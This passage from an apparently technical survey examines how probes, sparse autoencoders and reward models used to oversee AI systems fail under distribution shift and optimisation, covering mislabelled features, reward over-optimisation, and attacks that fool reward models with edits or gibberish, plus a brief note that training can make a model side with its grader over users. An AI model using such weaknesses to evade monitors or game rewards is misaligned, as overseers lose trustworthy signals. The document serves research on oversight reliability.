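| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

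The two probes differ by only 0.09 on familiar data, so it is hard to tell from that data that one of them will do worse than chance elsewhere. For short answers, only one probing method beat the untrained baseline on unfamiliar data, and only in one setting. For long answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

Linear probes still worked well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset. Correctness was therefore still decodable, but its relationship to the activations changed from one dataset to another. Part of the drop in performance also depended on how the team measured correctness. With a language model judging the answers, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its score on familiar data when tested on a different task, compared with 56% under the main measure. Kramár and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes on Gemini in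 conversations with several turns.

A probe can also track something related to its target rather than the target itself. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested readouts of whether a program written by a language model was correct. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a readout ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the programming language changed between training and testing, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. The readouts had largely learned which problems the model tends to get wrong. That is useful for deciding what to check, but an overseer who treated a readout's output as a verdict on a particular program would be misled.

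These tests changed the topic, task or programming language, but did not search for the worst small change, so the failures don't prove that a probe relies on non-robust features in the adversarial sense. A probe that measures word association could withstand every small change and still be wrong about which statements are true.

### Control without a reliable readout

A probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. One remedy is to look for the concept only where it affects the output. Campos and colleagues tried this with two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked each model whether a program was correct, and it had to answer "Yes" or "No".

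The team ran the model on two programs, copied the part of the activations in a six-dimensional subspace from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. They used training to adjust the subspace until the second run gave the first run's answer. If the swap usually works, the subspace controls the answer. They then trained a probe on those six dimensions alone and used its confidence to predict whether the model's answer was right.

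This helped for Qwen3-Coder. When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while the subspace probe's fell only to 0.73 from the same starting point. Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the benefit did not come from using fewer dimensions. But when trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical coding tasks, both the ordinary probe and the subspace probe scored slightly below chance.

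In gpt-oss, subspaces that gave more control over the model did not always give more useful probes. In layers 17 to 21, the swap worked 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe on the same subspaces scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new programming languages, no better than random subspaces. In two earlier layers, the swap worked 54% to 64% of the time, but the probe scored up to 0.68.

The result is less surprising given that the swap tests whether a subspace controls the model's answer, while the probe had to predict whether that answer was right. A subspace can control wrong answers as strongly as right ones. Still, the result shows that a successful intervention does not validate a readout for every purpose. Campos and colleagues add that a swap can work through pathways the model does not normally use.

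### What an SAE optimises

An SAE approximates the activations h by a sum of learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength z that cannot be negative:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training then lowers

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, S measures how much the SAE uses its directions, and λ sets the weight given to S. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

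Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in a sparse autoencoder's loss rewards a direction for matching a human concept or affecting the model's output. A fragile pattern can therefore have its own direction if it accounts for enough of the activations, and an important pattern can lack one if it is weak or rare.

The pressure to use few directions can also distort familiar concepts. Suppose one direction stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer direction by building the first concept into the second. The starts-with-L direction then stays inactive on "lion", which researchers call feature absorption. In such cases, an overseer would be wrong to conclude from an inactive direction that its concept is absent.

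An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. This is discouraging for safety, since a model might deceive people only rarely.

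The team also trained SAEs on real language models with parts of each SAE held at or near random values. In the main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge. But in one of the three variants, each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left a lot of room to learn. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs, because a high score on a test that barely separates partly random SAEs from normal ones doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

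### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a model had one true list of features and SAEs could find it, repeated training runs should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the directions of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. An SAE has one vector for detecting each feature and another for reconstructing it. They counted a feature as shared only if both vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

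Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and an older SAE design was more stable than the newer one used for most of the tests.

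People could understand many of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the most similar feature in another SAE responded to something else. A clear label therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature, and any one SAE is likely to lack features that people could have understood. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

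More data helps, though slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, so an overseer who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped training too early.

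In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though most appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. That average is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

The unstable features were rarer and more superficial. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but different SAEs seem to divide that region along different axes.

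This answers part of the worry, because if the region is reproducible, an overseer could monitor it instead of relying on any single direction within it. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects on ordinary text. A non-robust feature could have a small average effect and still change the output when someone pushes it to an unusual level.

### From a direction to its label

Researchers usually label a direction from the examples that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help. As with image units, these examples may be a poor guide to what activates it moderately.

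In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B with probes that used only SAE directions, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They expected the SAE directions to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no consistent benefit. On eight tasks where the test data differed in distribution from the training data, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

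One direction, whose label described mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the direction did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label fitted the examples it was based on, but the direction detected something closer to an English phrase than to the concept the label named.

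Other labels were wrong in different ways. A direction that identified Italy-related prompts with an AUC of 0.989 was labeled as representing names of researchers and scientific authors. Another, labeled as representing strings of numbers, separated headlines from the Obama years from other headlines with an AUC of 0.782. A third separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

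That last case shows that labels can also help. The team noticed the problem with the dataset because the examples that activated the direction most strongly were so obviously about punctuation. They then found the same problem by looking at the text an ordinary probe responded to most, so the SAE was convenient but not essential.

Image models have similar problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that represented Brazil in CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, they found one that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a well-known pavement pattern, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. In DINOv2, which learned from images without text, the closest direction also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps.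 Someone who looked only at the Brazilian pictures might have given both directions the same label.

Larger SAE dictionaries sometimes match human concepts less well than smaller ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they matched SAE directions in CLIP and DINOv2 to concepts that people had marked in the data, then checked the matches by changing specific attributes.

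### The residual

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be small and still matter to the model. Suppose a later layer computes a score from two independent parts of the activations. One part accounts for 99% of the variance and has a weight of 1, and the other accounts for 1% and has a weight of 10. Weights are squared when computing variance, so the parts contribute 0.99 and 1.00 to the variance of the score. An SAE that captured only the first part would explain 99% of the variance in the activations but only about half of the variance in the score.

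*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the residuals of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, meaning the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the typical residual, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE, so the residuals are not purely random noise. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same words as small ones.

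The linearly predictable part of an SAE's residual could include features that the dictionary has not yet learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this for specialised text. It compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller residual, and less of it was linearly predictable, so a better-targeted dictionary can capture some of what a general one misses.

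The part of an SAE's error that can't be predicted linearly may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of Gemma, Engels and colleagues found that this part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, if the number of active directions was fixed. SAEs trained on it also produced less interpretable features. When the team replaced the original activations with the SAE's output, the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder each made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

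The residual may contain familiar features that are too rare to get their own direction, combinations that do not fit a sum of directions, and fitting errors, so its size does not show how much of a model is alien to people. Shi and colleagues also point out that published figures for this "dark matter" measure different quantities and are not interchangeable.

### Small changes to the input

If SAE labels describe the meaning of a text, most of them should still apply after a small edit that preserves that meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used another language model to replace one word in a text with a synonym, then compared the sets of most active SAE directions before and after. Only 66% to 73% of the directions stayed in the set.

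Some of that turnover may be harmless. A tiny change in strength can make two directions trade places across the cut-off for the most active set, and the measure counts this swap as heavily as the loss of the strongest direction. None of the individual directions the team tracked switched on or off after a synonym replacement. Deliberately chosen changes to a single token had larger effects and could switch off directions with clear, well-supported labels.

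Those deliberate changes barely affected ordinary probes on the model's raw activations, which detected broad properties such as whether a request was harmful. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's representation stayed largely intact and that the SAE's description of it was fragile. That conclusion is reasonable for those broad properties, but the result does not show that the probes were robust, because the team chose the changes to disrupt the SAE. A fair comparison would search separately for the changes that most disrupt each readout.

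Better training can reduce some of this brittleness. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." so that words that usually occur together would do so less often. They wanted to stop the SAE from merging general concepts into specific ones, which is called absorption. With about 20 active directions, absorption fell on both models tested. Average performance on the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues improved by 1.48% for Pythia 160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Random masking is very different from adversarial training, so these gains are evidence about unfamiliar data, not worst-case changes.

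### Where a non-robust feature would appear

If a model relies on a non-robust feature that no one has a word for, an SAE could give that feature its own direction. The examples that activate the direction most strongly would have nothing obvious in common, and an overseer would probably leave it unlabelled or dismiss it as noise. This is the least harmful outcome, because the overseer can see that something is unexplained. But directions with low interpretability scores are common in SAEs, and most of them may be noise or poorly separated familiar features.

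The feature could also get a misleading label, and the dictionary would then look complete. For example, someone might label a speckle "fur" because it always accompanies fur. Researchers could easily have labelled the punctuation direction "AI-written text" if no one had checked.

Finally, the harmful pattern could remain in the residual, which has no features to label. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that language models were harder to attack when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer. This would make sense if attacks rely partly on what the SAE discards. The CLIP experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests otherwise, since most attacks survived the SAE's reconstruction. In that experiment, the harmful pattern may have been spread over many directions, each with a harmless-looking label.

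For image classifiers, an SAE could make the proposed relabelling test, in which researchers remove the nameable features from a perturbation, more precise. Researchers could use it to split the perturbation's effect on the activations into directions with well-tested labels, other directions, and the residual, then check which part a new classifier can learn the classes from.

### What interventions can settle

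Defenders of SAEs can reply that a label need not be perfect if tests show that the direction affects the model. Stevens and colleagues argue for such tests. They suppressed directions for bird markings and found that an image model's species predictions changed as expected. In a model that labels each region of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the other regions. These interventions showed that the directions influence the model's output, which a correlation across examples could not have established.

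Their method also shows what such a test can and cannot reach. It changes the strength of a chosen direction, reconstructs the activations, and adds the original residual back. Everything else cancels, so if the strength of direction d changes by Δ, the new activations are simply

h′ = h + Δ · d

Because the residual is the same before and after, the SAE's errors don't distort the result, but the test also can't show whether the residual matters.

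The formula contains the direction but not the label. Suppose d is 0.8 times a direction for fur plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction for a faint speckle. Its strongest examples all show fur, so researchers label it "fur". A later layer computes a score for "cat" by adding the amount of fur to three times the amount of speckle. Raising d by 1 then raises the score by 0.8 through fur and by 1.8 through speckle. The intervention correctly shows that d affects the score, but more than two-thirds of the effect comes from speckle, which the label omits.

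The same limit applies to steering, in which developers push a model's activations along a direction to change its behaviour. If pushing along an "honesty" direction makes answers more honest, the direction has some causal influence on honesty. It might also make the answers shorter or more cautious, and no one will notice unless they also measure length and caution.

Photo edits like those proposed for testing image units could serve as a second check. In the fur example, editing a picture to remove one unit of d's fur while leaving the speckle intact would lower the score by 0.8, whereas lowering d by 1 would lower it by 2.6. From the difference of 1.8, a researcher could tell that the label is incomplete, but not what is missing. The check works only if the edit leaves the speckle intact, which is hard to guarantee because nobody can see the speckle.

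## Reward models under optimisation pressure

Errors in a probe or an SAE can mislead a person, but errors in a reward model can also change the model it scores, because developers train that model to score higher. Optimisation does find errors in reward models, but most of the known ones differ from the non-robust features of image classifiers. This only partly fits premise 4, which is that learned overseers share the weakness of image classifiers and that optimisation finds it. The evidence comes mainly from language models, with some from image generators.

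### From pairwise choices to a training target

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), which it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31.

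A reward model's training loss depends only on the differences in score between answers that people compared, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the score of an answer unlike any in the training data, although the model will still give that answer a score.

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard objective, which training tries to maximise:

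E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π₀, averaged over answers sampled from π. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Like an adversarial attack, this training searches for inputs that a fixed network scores highly. But an attack on a classifier makes a small change to an existing picture, while this search covers whole answers that don't have to resemble any particular text. The penalty restrains the search, but it measures how unlikely an answer was for the starting model, not how the answer reads to a person. Suppose the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain answer. Always giving that answer would produce a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty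 would be 1.4 points, so training would still favour the answer if the reward model overrated it by 5 points.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) connected reward model exploitation to adversarial inputs. It also noted that an attacker can often create any input, while an agent may have to produce a misleading input by acting in its environment. A language model can in principle write any text, but it learns only from the answers it happens to try.

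### Three ways to overrate an answer

A reward model may have learned a pattern that predicts human preferences but that no reader would notice. It may have learned a pattern that readers can see but would not accept as a reason for a high score, such as length or flattery. Or an answer may be so unlike the model's training data that its score is arbitrary.

Only invisible patterns closely match the non-robust features of image classifiers. Response length is easy to see, and reversing its effect usually takes a lot of padding or cutting. An arbitrary score reflects no pattern in human preferences, so it is more like the "bugs" Nakkiran constructed by exploiting flaws in a single network.

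The causes also need different remedies. People can catch flattery by reading a sample of answers, and more varied training data can correct some arbitrary scores. Both remedies could fail on an invisible pattern, because readers would miss it and the new data might contain it too.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

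One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that number, the average gold score closely followed

gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

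| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.07 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.25, or about 12 samples, and almost all of the gain is gone by 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

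For reinforcement learning, which updates the language model itself, the formula d(α − β log d) fit the gold score best. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under optimisation. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. They also warned that the curves might no longer fit once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Højmark and colleagues found in July 2026 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader over its users or developers.

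The rise and fall in true quality does not show what kind of error the reward model made. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator produces answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Picking an answer at random gives an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of four raises the average to 0.84, because A is usually chosen. With 100 answers, C appears 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.47. These averages are the same whether C's score comes from flattery, an invisible pattern or an accident.

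Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, since under their assumptions simple noise would slow the gains but not reverse them. They did not identify the patterns responsible. Answer length alone does not seem to explain the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not remove it.

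An experiment that uses a gold model may also fail to detect when answers exploit invisible patterns. If the gold model relied on such a pattern, the proxy could learn it from the labels, and answers that exploited it would score higher with both models. The experiment would then count the exploitation as a real improvement.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest gold reward optimisation can reach grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

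They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. The results are therefore clearer evidence of very slow growth than of the exact formula, although √(log M) had a clearer lead for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

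If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

The theory behind the rule is also relevant to premise 4. Aouad and colleagues treat the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons then provide no information about answers that nobody compared. If p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K is the limit on KL divergence, the expected gain cannot exceed

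σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The model contains no misleading patterns, fragile or otherwise. A lack of information is enough to limit what optimisation can achieve, so this limit would still apply to a reward model without non-robust features.

### Small edits to text

If reward models rely heavily on patterns that people cannot see, edits that readers barely notice should often change their rankings. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of edit that should leave the better answer on top. One edit replaced letters with identical-looking characters, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic one. The accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 51%, about the same as guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 59%.

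Readers cannot see the character substitution, but a computer stores the two characters differently, so the edit may have made ordinary words unrecognisable to the models. It therefore isn't good evidence that the models used an invisible pattern.

Another test shows that a non-robust feature can be easy for people to see. In the benchmark's maths problems, preferred solutions always put the final answer in a box, while rejected ones put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. The format fits the formal definition of a non-robust feature because it predicts the right choice on the original pairs and a small edit reverses that link.

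Visible cues could also outweigh the substance of an answer. When the team added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one, one model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%. Adding "bad" to both programs lowered it only to 90%.

These edits followed fixed rules. Attackers can also search for the most damaging edits, and the results depend on how long they search. Bukharin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms to attack three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed that the attack had fooled the models in only 13% to 20% of cases. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round. Their attacks raised a rejected answer above the preferred one in 93% to 99% of cases.

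The longer attacks needed an average of 49 to 98 rounds, depending on the type of edit, and most readers would notice dozens of changes. Success depended only on the scores, so some edits may have improved the rejected answer. Text reward models are clearly vulnerable to combinations of many small edits, but there is much less evidence that a few unnoticeable edits can exploit something like the non-robust features of images.

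### Searching over whole answers

Larger changes reveal worse failures. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model targeted. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

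All these flaws are visible, and they differed between models. Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This suggests that the flaws come from individual networks rather than from a pattern in human preferences, but the method favours that result. The team required a second reward model to disagree, which filtered out patterns that both models had learned, much as Nakkiran's attack filtered out features shared by image classifiers.

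Ordinary training found far fewer flaws than the dedicated attack. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its answers fooled the reward model on 7.6% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the dedicated attack, and often remained good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Whether optimisation finds a weakness therefore depends on where and how hard it searches.

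Other cases from ordinary training also involve habits that are visible in the text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning. Training against these models produced near-perfect scores while the share of correct answers stagnated, and part of the increase in reward came from changes in style.

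Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped even the requirement that answers be readable. They scrambled a language model's output by replacing each token with another under a fixed mapping, then trained the language model, without a KL penalty, to raise the reward model's score for the scrambled text. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on a standard benchmark.

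| Text scored by the reward model | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gave most gibberish low scores, and the search found rare exceptions. In a variant that scrambled the text differently, the score also depended strongly on length. The first 1,792 tokens of the fooling answers scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

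These results look most like a reward model giving arbitrary scores to unfamiliar text, but the gibberish could also contain patterns that people can't see. Adversarial perturbations to images also look like noise, yet they can carry real information about the target class. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish contained a concentrated form of some feature that predicts human preferences in ordinary answers.

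### Image generators as the closest match

The analogy with adversarial attacks is stronger when developers train an image generator. They can calculate how each pixel affects the reward and pass that information back to the generator's parameters, so the generator learns from the same calculation an attacker would use. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured how easily small changes to an image could lower its reward. They called this quantity sharpness:

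S = E[ r(x) − min over ε of r(x + ε) ], where ε is a change smaller than a set limit

Kim and Sim trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the score of one reward model and used two others as stand-ins for human preferences. When reward sharpness was higher, the other two models' scores tended to be lower, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Kim and Sim concluded that the generator was exploiting directions in which tiny changes greatly increase the reward without improving the pictures.

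This is the most direct evidence that reward models share the weakness of image classifiers, but it has limits. The measurements came from training with a single reward model, and sharpness and quality could both have changed during training without one causing the other. The two substitute reward models may also have non-robust features of their own.

Images optimised against a reward model often look wrong to people as well. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports excessive detail and fine-grained noise, and *MIRA* (2025) describes oversaturated colours and unnatural contrast. Training may first exploit invisible patterns and then amplify them until they become visible, since nothing keeps the changes small.

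Kim and Sim reduce reward hacking without changing the reward model. They score each image by the approximate lowest reward among its close neighbours, so the generator gains little from a high score that a tiny change to the image would remove. They also apply small worst-case changes to the generator's parameters. Each method helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

### What repairs achieve

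Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On difficult chat questions, editing the pairs then lowered accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. When they used the reward models to choose among 64 answers or to select training examples, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of cases.

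Tamber and colleagues compared how well several repairs withstood their stronger attacks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. One repair makes small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each token, much like adversarial training for images. The combined method adds training on typos, word swaps and inserted sentences.

| Training method | Typos and reordered words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps proposed by a language model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
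|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 62.7% |
| Small changes to token representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

The method closest to adversarial training for images helped only a little. If reward models failed mainly because they are fragile to tiny changes, it should have helped more. The test isn't decisive, because replacing a whole token may be a much larger change than the training covered. Paraphrase training also did worse here than in reWordBench, probably because an attacker who searches can avoid the kinds of edit that this training handles well.

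Even an incomplete repair can improve later training. Tamber and colleagues applied the combined method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained a language model against it. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred this model's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. The rest were ties. The model trained with the repaired reward model also stayed closer to its starting point.

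Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the answers that fooled the reward model to its training data as rejected examples. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, but this took about three times as much computation. In the simulated setting, the repair mainly prevented the later decline and raised peak quality only slightly. The theory of Aouad and colleagues may explain this, since blocking bad answers adds little information about which good answers are best.

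Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, with diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues had similarly derived that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

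### Looking inside the reward model

Interpretability tools can help people repair a reward model's known errors. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of their last activations, r = w · h. *HARVE* (2026) compares activations for good answers with those for matching answers that exploit a flaw, and finds a set of directions that separate them. It then removes from w the part that lies along those directions:

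w′ = w − Σ (w · uᵢ) uᵢ

The directions uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After the edit, movement along any of them no longer affects the score. *HARVE* tests the edit on eight reward models, using a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs that cover 13 known patterns of reward hacking. The edit made the models more robust while preserving their general ability, and worked better than further training. No single direction captured the problem, which suggests that reward hacking involves more than one surface cue.

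The method needs examples of each flaw, so someone must already know what to look for. SAEs can find features without such examples. *SAFER* (2025) uses an SAE to find safety-related features in a reward model, then checks them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data. But as with any other model, the SAE can miss a pattern that people can't see, or the pattern can end up with a misleading label.

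*IR³* (2026) separates an estimated reward into a "clean" part and a "hacking" part, then retrains the language model to pursue only the clean part or to avoid the hacking part. If the separation puts an invisible pattern in the clean part, training will still reward that pattern.

### The same weakness or a broader failure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a case of making decisions with an inaccurate model. A reward model can fit the available judgements well and still be wrong about the answers that optimisation leads to. On this view, non-robust features are only one possible cause of the errors. The evidence for text favours this broader account, because most of the known flaws are visible and a lack of data alone can limit progress. Reward models for text resemble image classifiers mainly because both can be subjected to a search for high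 scores. Reward models for image generators may also share the classifiers' underlying weakness.

Results from groups of reward models suggest that reward hacking has a mixture of causes. Bukharin and colleagues note that combining several reward models slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Errors specific to one network should partly cancel out, while errors that all the networks learned from the data should remain. These shared errors could include a preference for long answers or for a pattern people can't see.

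Researchers may also find visible flaws more often because they look for flaws by reading answers. An invisible pattern would appear only as an unexplained rise in reward. A version of the next-class relabelling experiment could test for such patterns more directly. Researchers would make seemingly trivial changes to rejected answers until a reward model preferred them, then train a new reward model on the reversed preferences. If the new model could still predict ordinary human preferences, the changes must have carried real information that readers did not notice. If it learned the reversed preferences instead, the first model's errors were probably specific to that model.

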